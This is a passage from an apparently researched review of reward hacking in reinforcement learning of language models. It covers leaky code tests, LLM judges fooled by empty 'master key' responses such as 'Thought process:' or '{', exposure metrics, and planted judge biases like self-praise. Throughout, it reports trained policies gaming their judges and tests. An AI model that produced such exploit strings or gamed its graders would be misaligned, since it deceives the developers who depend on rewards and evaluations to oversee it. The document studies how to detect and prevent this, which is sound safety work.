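The benchmark, MBPP, consists of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and number of steps. One set's reward came from the original tests, and the other's came from the added tests. Zhang then used the added tests to evaluate both sets on 292 other tasks. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. Zhang repeated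 it with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size.

The leaky tests did little measurable harm. Qwen models trained on them finished 0.20 points behind on the held-out tasks, and the upper confidence bound of 0.75 points was well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs at both the start and end of training. The share didn't increase in the other two model families or in longer runs of 800 steps, though there were too few Llama runs to rule out a modest increase.

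False positives here are programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 from the Qwen runs, and 47.6% (with an interval of 36% to 61%) contained real bugs. In most other cases the program was acceptable and the additional test was faulty, for example because it used an invalid input. The share of real bugs was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, whose programs received the least thorough check.

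The false positives were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and identified tasks where some passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Fixing the worst 18 of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of all the false positives. The untrained models already wrote most of the characteristic wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

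This is good evidence that a checker with real holes can be harmless, but the runs gave the model little opportunity to learn to exploit them. The totals imply about 6,400 sampled programs per run, in groups of eight, so each task came up only about three times in 400 steps, and a specific wrong program had few chances to be reinforced. Training also raised the held-out MBPP score by less than three points, so the 1.5-point margin is more than half of the gain.

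The results only partly match the theory. If a test suite mostly separates right programs from wrong ones, J is above zero and the wrong ones should die out. The false positives' share of the reward shrank slightly in the DeepSeek runs but stayed level in the Qwen and Llama runs. The theory assumes that wrong programs earn less than right ones on average, but programs that exploit a hole in the test suite earn exactly as much. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, all the accepted programs were false positives, so the update reinforced only wrong programs.

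### One over-accepted pattern

J averages over all wrong answers, so it can hide a rare kind that the judge almost always accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones. One wrong answer in a hundred follows an empty pattern, such as an introduction with no solution after it, and the judge accepts 99% of these. The false-positive rate is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.03, so J ≈ 0.92. By this measure the judge looks excellent, and much better than either of the two that Gupta and Joshi cite.

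In the simplest replicator equation, each kind of answer grows at a rate equal to its own acceptance rate minus the average. Right answers gain on ordinary wrong ones at a rate of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The empty pattern gains on right answers at a rate of 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04. If half the answers are right at the start, training goes like this, in arbitrary units of time:

| Time | Right | Ordinary wrong | Empty pattern | Average reward | J |
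|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 93.1% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| 115 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| 200 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 0.99 | −0.04 |

At first, training removes almost all ordinary mistakes, and accuracy reaches 98.6%. By then nearly all the remaining wrong answers follow the empty pattern, so the false-positive rate has risen from 3% to 95% even though the judge hasn't changed. Accuracy peaks exactly when J reaches zero and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in 2022.

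Rad and colleagues mention that error rates can drift during training, but the equation for p still gives the right direction at every moment. The argument for soft rewards also needs the J measured before training to stay positive throughout. A change in the mix of wrong answers can't affect J if the judge treats them all alike. Otherwise, training removes the mistakes the judge catches and keeps the ones it misses.

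The decline is slow because the judge accepts the pattern only slightly more often than right answers. A run that stopped at time 50 would look like a success. GRPO can also keep a rare pattern rare for longer than this simple equation predicts. In the version of the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO, the push on each kind of answer depends on how often the policy samples it. The pattern at first becomes less common relative to right answers, and it starts gaining on them only when it is about twelve times as common as the remaining ordinary mistakes.

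Hard prompts make it easier for the pattern to spread. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that an accepted response has an advantage of √(rejected/accepted), using the counts in its group. In a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of 1 if four pass, but √7 ≈ 2.65 if it is the only one that passes. On a prompt that the policy can hardly ever solve, that one response may well be the empty pattern. The pattern can then crowd out right answers even if the judge accepts both equally often, because the result that the most common method crowds out the others depends only on acceptance, not on whether the answers are right.

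These equations also treat each kind of answer as separate, whereas in a neural network a change that favors one kind of answer affects the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this case for a fixed checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They find two influences on the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

- Wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones. This always pushes their share up, and the push gets stronger as the share grows.
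- A change that favors right answers over rejected ones may also favor accepted wrong answers over right ones, or the reverse. If it is the reverse and the effect is strong enough, the wrong answers' share shrinks.

The second influence is one way a flawed checker could remain harmless, but developers can't confirm from the training record alone that it has. Moya and colleagues compare two cases in which the checker gives identical verdicts, but all the accepted answers are right in one case and some are wrong in the other. The prompts, responses and rewards follow the same distribution in both, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish them. Someone who reads the empty responses can, because they know something about correctness that the rewards don't contain.

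### Uniform and concentrated errors in training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in controlled training runs. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program could check every answer exactly, and the researchers altered its verdicts in chosen ways. With correct verdicts, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

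Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final accuracy, as the theory predicts. But when false positives were concentrated on answers close to the right one, accuracy rose and then stalled. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, which left the model almost nothing to learn from.

When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Not every accepted word caused a collapse. The outcome depends on which habits come with the word and how common they are before training.

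J at the start of training was a poor guide to how training turned out. In one test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with fewer false positives, and therefore a higher J, than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. In another test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so J started close to zero, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered.

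The researchers planted these errors themselves, in a simple task. But Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in a wider survey, finding that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. In one set of results they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, though J would normally be well above zero at 81% accuracy. The survey's evidence is not very diverse, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

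The theory is less developed, and no formula yet predicts from a judge's error rates whether a training run will be safe. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has extended the analysis of random errors to exploitable ones under GRPO-style updates. Moya and colleagues allow errors to depend on the response, but they assume plain gradient ascent, without GRPO's normalization.

### What counts as a false positive

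All these error rates depend on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a response that earns a reward but fails the standard the designer intends, and they point out that the designer has to choose that standard. A correct number reached by faulty reasoning is a success if only the final answer matters, but a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

Suppose 60 answers out of 100 end in the right number, and 15 of those 60 rest on invalid reasoning. A checker that compares final numbers perfectly has J = 1 if an answer needs only the right number to count as correct. If the same answers must also have valid reasoning, 55 are wrong and the same checker accepts 15 of them, so its false-positive rate is 27% and its J is 0.73.

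An exact check of the final answer can be a less accurate reward than a rubric when solutions must also have a valid derivation. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found many solutions that jump to the correct answer without one, apparently because the model had memorized the answer. They trained a reward model to grade the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. Policies trained with it made 71% fewer of these jumps and did better on four mathematics benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer.

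When a reward comes from a rubric, measuring its error against that same rubric can hide errors completely. The padded answer about boric acid was a false positive for a reader who wanted correct chemistry, but it met the rubric's standard, so a stronger judge using the same rubric would accept it too.

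## Which of a judge's mistakes does training find?

A policy learns only from responses it produces, so a judge's mistake affects training only if the policy sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. Accuracy tests rarely reveal such mistakes because they mostly use genuine attempts at a question, which judges usually grade well.

### Two runs that ended in nonsense

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a training run in which a language model graded another model's solutions to mathematics problems. Training went well, and then the reward jumped to its maximum, as if the model being trained were solving every problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them a 100% probability of being right.

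Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, meaning that a person can see it is wrong but a network confidently scores it as right. Karpathy argues that the judge had never seen anything like "dhdhdhdh" during its own training, so its verdict was pure extrapolation. Gao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the falls they measured in 2022. Karpathy thinks a policy is almost certain to find such weak spots in a judge with billions of parameters. He suggested that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. Developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other adversarial examples. He guessed that repeated patching would make them harder to find, though he wasn't sure.

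Karpathy did not name the models or say how long the run lasted, so it is hard to know how typical the run was. His limit of 20 steps is too low as a general rule, since Gunjal and colleagues trained against a judge for 300 steps and their policies improved, including on a test with an answer key.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure by accident, which they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each response matched a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence surged despite a small KL penalty in the reward. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with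 just "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

This should have been a favorable case for a soft reward. The judge had a reference answer and was ten times the size of the policy. It also agreed closely with the majority verdict of five of the researchers, who graded 500 ordinary responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

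Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on ten empty responses, which they call "master keys". These include a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table gives the share that each judge accepted across five sets of questions, with its agreement with people on ordinary responses:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Master keys accepted, average | Worst case |
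|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agrees with people more closely than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it accepts five times as many empty answers. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of how it treats empty ones.

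### Why a capable judge accepts an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges partly solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. They tested this by giving the judge only the response and the reference, without the question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of master keys fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question therefore helps less on open-domain questions, which need a judge more than arithmetic problems do. Many open-ended answers also make no sense without the question.

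Letting the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help. Its acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from mixed subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 ordinary graded responses and added 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted only 0.1% of the master keys on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten keys was in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90. A patch can evidently protect against strings it doesn't contain, which is better than Karpathy's argument might suggest. However, an earlier judge trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case, so most of the improvement came from those examples. Zhao and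 colleagues tested the retrained judge on fixed strings and did not train a new policy against it, so a policy might still have found other weaknesses.

Training a judge can also make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with a two-stage checker. A rule graded each answer first, and a model judge reconsidered only the answers that the rule rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge, the Qwen model averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for the rule alone, and showed no sign of reward hacking. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge, which made it more accurate on the answers that the rule had rejected. Of those it accepted, 73% were right, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49%. But the Qwen model learned to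 hack the fine-tuned judge, and its best checkpoint scored only 55.6.

This result depends on how often the policy writes each kind of nonsense answer. Judge accuracy can't explain it, and neither can the number of flaws in a judge, since the original DeepSeek judge also accepted many nonsense answers when researchers tested it directly.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a measure called exposure:

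exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of responses the policy samples in each training step, p is the share of them that follow a given pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure, N × p × f, is the number of times per step that the pattern is rewarded at the start of training. For example, if a policy answers with a lone "{" 2.46% of the time and the judge accepts it on 69% of problems, a step of 256 responses rewards it about 4.3 times. If the policy never samples a pattern or the judge always rejects it, training does not reward it.

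The experiment used 14 patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. They included random characters, a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Seven models served as judges. On the policy's ordinary answers, the six judges that the researchers measured had a balanced accuracy between 93% and 99%. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained as an assistant, working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It hardly ever produced any of the patterns, so the researchers planted them:

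1. They tested each judge on each pattern across 471 problems to measure f.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so that every pattern appeared once at each dose.
3. They sampled 4,000 responses from each version at each level of difficulty to measure p, and recorded the exposures before training.
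4. They trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty.
5. Every ten steps, they tested the policy on held-out problems and compared the judge's verdicts with those of a hidden rule-based checker. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of responses that followed it, were wrong and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

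Rotating the doses changes how often a pattern appears in each of the three versions, while the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern stays the same. The experiment can therefore separate the effects of frequency and false-positive rate.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges, two difficulty levels and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and it was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

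Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the 24 core runs, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate 0.937, so a careful test of the judge already identifies most of the dangerous patterns. The policy's habits matter most for predicting which pattern it will exploit first. The judge's ordinary accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than chance.

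Exposure also explains the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted them on 13% and 37%. In the new experiment, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in one.

Planting 14 patterns meant replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. Six further runs planted only two patterns each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair:

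| Judge | Planted pattern | Frequency | Acceptance | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of advanced analysis | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, step 60 |
| | Claim that theorems prove it | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes, step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove it | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, step 60 |
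| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | |

In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which of the judge's mistakes training would exploit, and each exploit began within the predicted range of steps. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

But exposure only predicts which pattern takes over first. In three of the four runs where the losing pattern had the higher acceptance rate, it later overtook the winner. At the start, patterns compete with ordinary attempts that the judge often rejects, so a more frequent pattern can get ahead even if the judge accepts it less often. Once the winner fills most of each group, the average reward approaches the winner's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. A pattern with low exposure at the start may therefore still take over later.

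Lyu and colleagues also tried patching in two runs, adding a rule that rejected the previously dominant pattern. A different pattern became dominant, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. This supports Karpathy's worry about patching one string at a time, although the policies here already had 13 other planted patterns to exploit.

Exposure also helps explain why exact checkers have a good record in mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that when three widely used rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. The checkers mostly erred by rejecting right answers, 14% of them on average, often because of an unfamiliar format. With a false-positive rate near zero, even a frequent wrong pattern has almost no exposure. The policy can get more reward by writing answers in a format that the checker can match,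 but that does little harm to their quality.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. With planted patterns, it occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and none of the 12 runs on easy problems, although some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

The reason seems to be that a pattern spreads under GRPO only if it beats its group's average. If q is the average acceptance rate, the pattern's expected advantage is roughly

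(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. On hard problems, a pattern that the judge accepts half the time has an expected advantage of (0.50 − 0.21)/0.41 ≈ +0.7, so training makes it more common. On easy problems, its expected advantage is (0.50 − 0.64)/0.48 ≈ −0.3, and it disappears because genuine attempts earn more reward. Even a pattern accepted 90% of the time has about three times the expected advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

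This calculation also explains the one wrong prediction in the patching runs. Exposure had predicted the fake system notice, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% average for all responses, so it had almost no advantage. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that multiplies a pattern's frequency by this expected advantage instead of by its false-positive rate. This score separates exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure does (0.993 versus 0.974).

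The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on hard and easy sets from the same source. Something other than difficulty could therefore explain part of the difference in exploitation, though the gap in acceptance rates held within one source. If difficulty is the cause, dropping the hard problems would make training safer but less useful, because those are also the problems where a policy has the most left to learn.

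### How rare the patterns are without planting

Before any planting, the researchers sampled 174,760 responses from the original policy, and only 19 of them, about one in 9,200, followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the total exposure would be below 0.03. The lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs was 1.92, about 70 times higher.

The results of the training runs are consistent with this estimate. The three control runs went through the same fine-tuning without planted patterns, and none showed exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used hard problems and the most vulnerable judge. In another unplanted run, against the judge that Huang and colleagues' policy had hacked, the policy produced five pattern responses out of 76,800. Planting didn't always lead to exploitation. No policy exploited xVerify, a core judge that gives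 its verdict without writing out any reasoning and accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems.

These results are evidence that a flaw in a judge does not always ruin training. The strings that often fool judges in direct tests had almost no effect on this policy over 300 training steps. Newer judges may also have fewer such flaws. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and every other string on at most 0.4%. The slightly older Qwen3.6-35B still accepted "{" on 84.7%.

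Longer runs could exploit mistakes that shorter runs don't. Lyu and colleagues fitted the time to exploitation as log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x, where t is the training step and x the exposure. Extending that line to an exposure of 0.028, the most that the 19 natural responses could produce, gives about 11,000 steps. The estimate is very rough because it lies far outside the data and assumes that all 19 responses follow one pattern that the judge always accepts. It also assumes that the policy doesn't drift toward or away from the pattern for other reasons. At 11,000 steps, a run would make about 160 passes over the training problems. Runs with exact checkers can make hundreds or thousands of passes, so 300 safe steps don't show that a judge would be safe in runs that long.

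Larger policies may write exploits outside the 14 patterns, which the experiment would not have counted as exploitation because its definition requires a known pattern. More samples per step would give a rare pattern more chances to appear, but ordinary responses would increase just as much, so the threshold of 1.92 may not apply to other batch sizes.

The starting policy matters too, and here the evidence is less reassuring. The policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues learned to hack their judges without anyone planting the hacks first. Both were 7-billion-parameter base models, while Lyu and colleagues started from a smaller model that already behaved as an assistant. A base model may often begin its solutions with a phrase like "Thought Process:", and then it only has to learn to stop there. Nobody measured how often those two policies produced the patterns before training,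 so this explanation is a guess.

Fine-tuning data can also make a pattern more frequent unintentionally. Lyu and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, in which Khalifa and colleagues found that reward hacking in about 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for the behavior to resurface during reinforcement learning. Developers who fine-tune on another model's outputs could therefore introduce unwanted behaviors. They can check for known ones by sampling the policy before reinforcement learning, which took Lyu and colleagues about 5% as many responses as a training run.

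### Biases that good answers can share

A response consisting only of "{" contains no work, so it is easy to recognize, and a competent model rarely produces it. Judges also have milder biases, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers. Good responses can have the features these biases favor, and policies already produce some of those features regularly. The rarity of nonsense answers is therefore little reason to expect training to miss the milder biases.

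Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such biases by adding known ones to a judge. Their system, CHERRL, uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to grade each response against its rubric, which gives the "clean" score. The same model separately checks for one chosen feature, and the policy receives a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present:

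reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm tone with phrases such as blessings, and praise of the response itself. For each feature, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and once on medical conversations from HealthBench.

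Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the total reward kept rising while the clean score fell or stopped improving. The researchers dated its onset to the step at which the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. They found no hacking for tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench, and suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover in the time available.

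Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the variation, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, which is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses than in poor ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
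|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On each task, features with higher odds ratios took hold earlier. This makes sense because a feature's total advantage is the bonus plus any difference in clean score between responses with and without it. If warm responses have the same average clean score as others, the advantage of warmth is the full 0.5 bonus. If self-praising responses have an average clean score 0.2 lower, the advantage of self-praise is only 0.3.

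The evidence is thin, though, with three points per task, and the early features were barely associated with good work (odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.09). The clearer pattern is that self-praise, which went with poor work, took much longer to spread. A drop in advantage from 0.5 to 0.3 would hardly explain a sevenfold delay by itself, so how often the policy praised itself at the start probably mattered too. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' results, since a feature that always earns the bonus differs from others mainly in its frequency.

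How fast a habit spreads after onset seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. Most of the rewarded features became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly. When asked to use it, the untrained policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the features spread.

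The policy found a milder bias before a more harmful one. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained on the clean score alone reached 47.4. Training with the tone bonus gave 43.2, which erased most of that gain, and training with the self-praise bonus gave 36.1, below the untrained model. The policy began exploiting the self-praise bonus almost 400 steps after the tone bonus, so a short trial run would have caught only the tone problem.

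CHERRL shows what happens when a judge has a strong, consistent bias, but it doesn't measure how often real judges have one. A bonus of 0.5 is large when clean scores run from 0 to 1. All the runs used the same small policy, and the clean score also comes from a language model, which may have its own biases.

Wang and colleagues used the same runs to test whether someone could detect the hacking without the hidden clean score. They built an agent that compares responses from different stages of training, looks for habits that are becoming more common, and tests its hypotheses with its own calculations. Its best version placed the onset of hacking within the researchers' reference range in four of the six hacked runs and was off by five and six steps in the other two. Monitors that read a fixed sample of responses, one training step at a time, missed the hacking in three runs. A warm closing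 line looks harmless in a single response, and the problem becomes visible only when the same line starts to appear in many responses. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

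## Do the rise-and-fall curves reappear under rubric rewards?

The rise-and-fall curves reappear when the training judge is weak. Wang and colleagues produced the pattern by planting a bias in the judge, so their result doesn't show what would happen with an ordinary one. Two sets of experiments in 2026 used unmodified judges and had stronger models regrade the policy's answers throughout training. When the training judge was weak, the scores they gave rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The falls ranged from less than one point to more than twenty.

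### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI ran the more controlled comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. All other settings were the same.

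The researchers estimated true quality with a reference judge, a stronger evaluator whose scores are not used in training. This judge was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the two sets of scores comes from how the models applied the criteria.

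On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its mistakes favored the policy. In medicine, 10.3% of its verdicts were wrong acceptances and 6.8% were wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists the same two figures, but they are shares of all verdicts, since they add up to 100% with the 82.9% agreement. Treating them as error rates understates how often the judge was wrong on both met and unmet criteria. If a quarter of the criteria were met, which is roughly what the panel found for the untrained model, the judge accepted about 14% of unmet criteria and rejected about 27% of met ones. J is then about 0.6, rather than the 0.83 obtained by treating the shares as error rates.

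To follow the judge's mistakes during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer 300 test prompts and then:

1. listed the criteria that the training judge now counted as met but had not counted 25 steps earlier,
2. marked those that all three panel models rejected,
3. divided the weight of the marked criteria by the weight of the whole list.

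If the list has ten equally weighted criteria and all three models on the panel reject the same four, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two models reject doesn't count.

| Domain | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
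| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was mistaken. The mistaken share of its total reward could be much lower, because this rate leaves out criteria that the policy had already met at the previous check. The rate should also rise somewhat as real improvement slows, even if the judge makes mistakes no more often, because the policy earns fewer genuine new credits. There was no such increase with the strong judge, whose scores stayed close to the panel's throughout.

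When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the panel's scores mostly leveled off. In medicine, they rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379, then fell to 0.360, losing about 15% of the gain. In science, they rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. On these prompts, the second half of training with the weak judge was more unproductive than harmful.

The fall is clearer on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

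| Step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 150 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a loss of a quarter, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%. Under the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level. Both policies scored well above the untrained model at the end of training.

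The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with Qwen2.5 policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. But the larger policies earned higher panel scores, and the 32-billion model scored best at step 400, its last checkpoint. Its answers had not yet become worse by the panel's standard, even though a growing share of its new credit was mistaken.

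### Ordinary grading mistakes

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 explained each case in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. They fell into three types of similar size. One criterion in the medical data, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit it in each of these ways:

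- It accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The answer says that plasma volume grows more but never mentions dilution.
- It reads in something that the answer doesn't state (34.6%). The answer says only that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers the rest.
- It matches too loosely (29.4%). The answer says that blood volume changes in pregnancy, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the specific claim.

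The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to trigger more of the mistakes the judge already made. Zhang found much the same with leaky test suites, where training rewarded wrong programs that the model already wrote.

These mistakes also help explain why the policy here learned to exploit the judge without any planted strings. Lyu and colleagues had to plant strings such as "{" because their policy almost never wrote them. Any policy that answers medical questions often writes sentences that partly satisfy a criterion, so it gains reward from the judge's mistakes from the first training step. Longer answers contain more such sentences. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the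 strong one.

### A steeper fall on unfamiliar questions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found larger falls. Their paper proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step as a remedy, but it also includes runs without this. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on questions from a different source than the training prompts. The medical questions came from the hardest part of HealthBench. The 368 science questions came from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, and did not appear in the training data.

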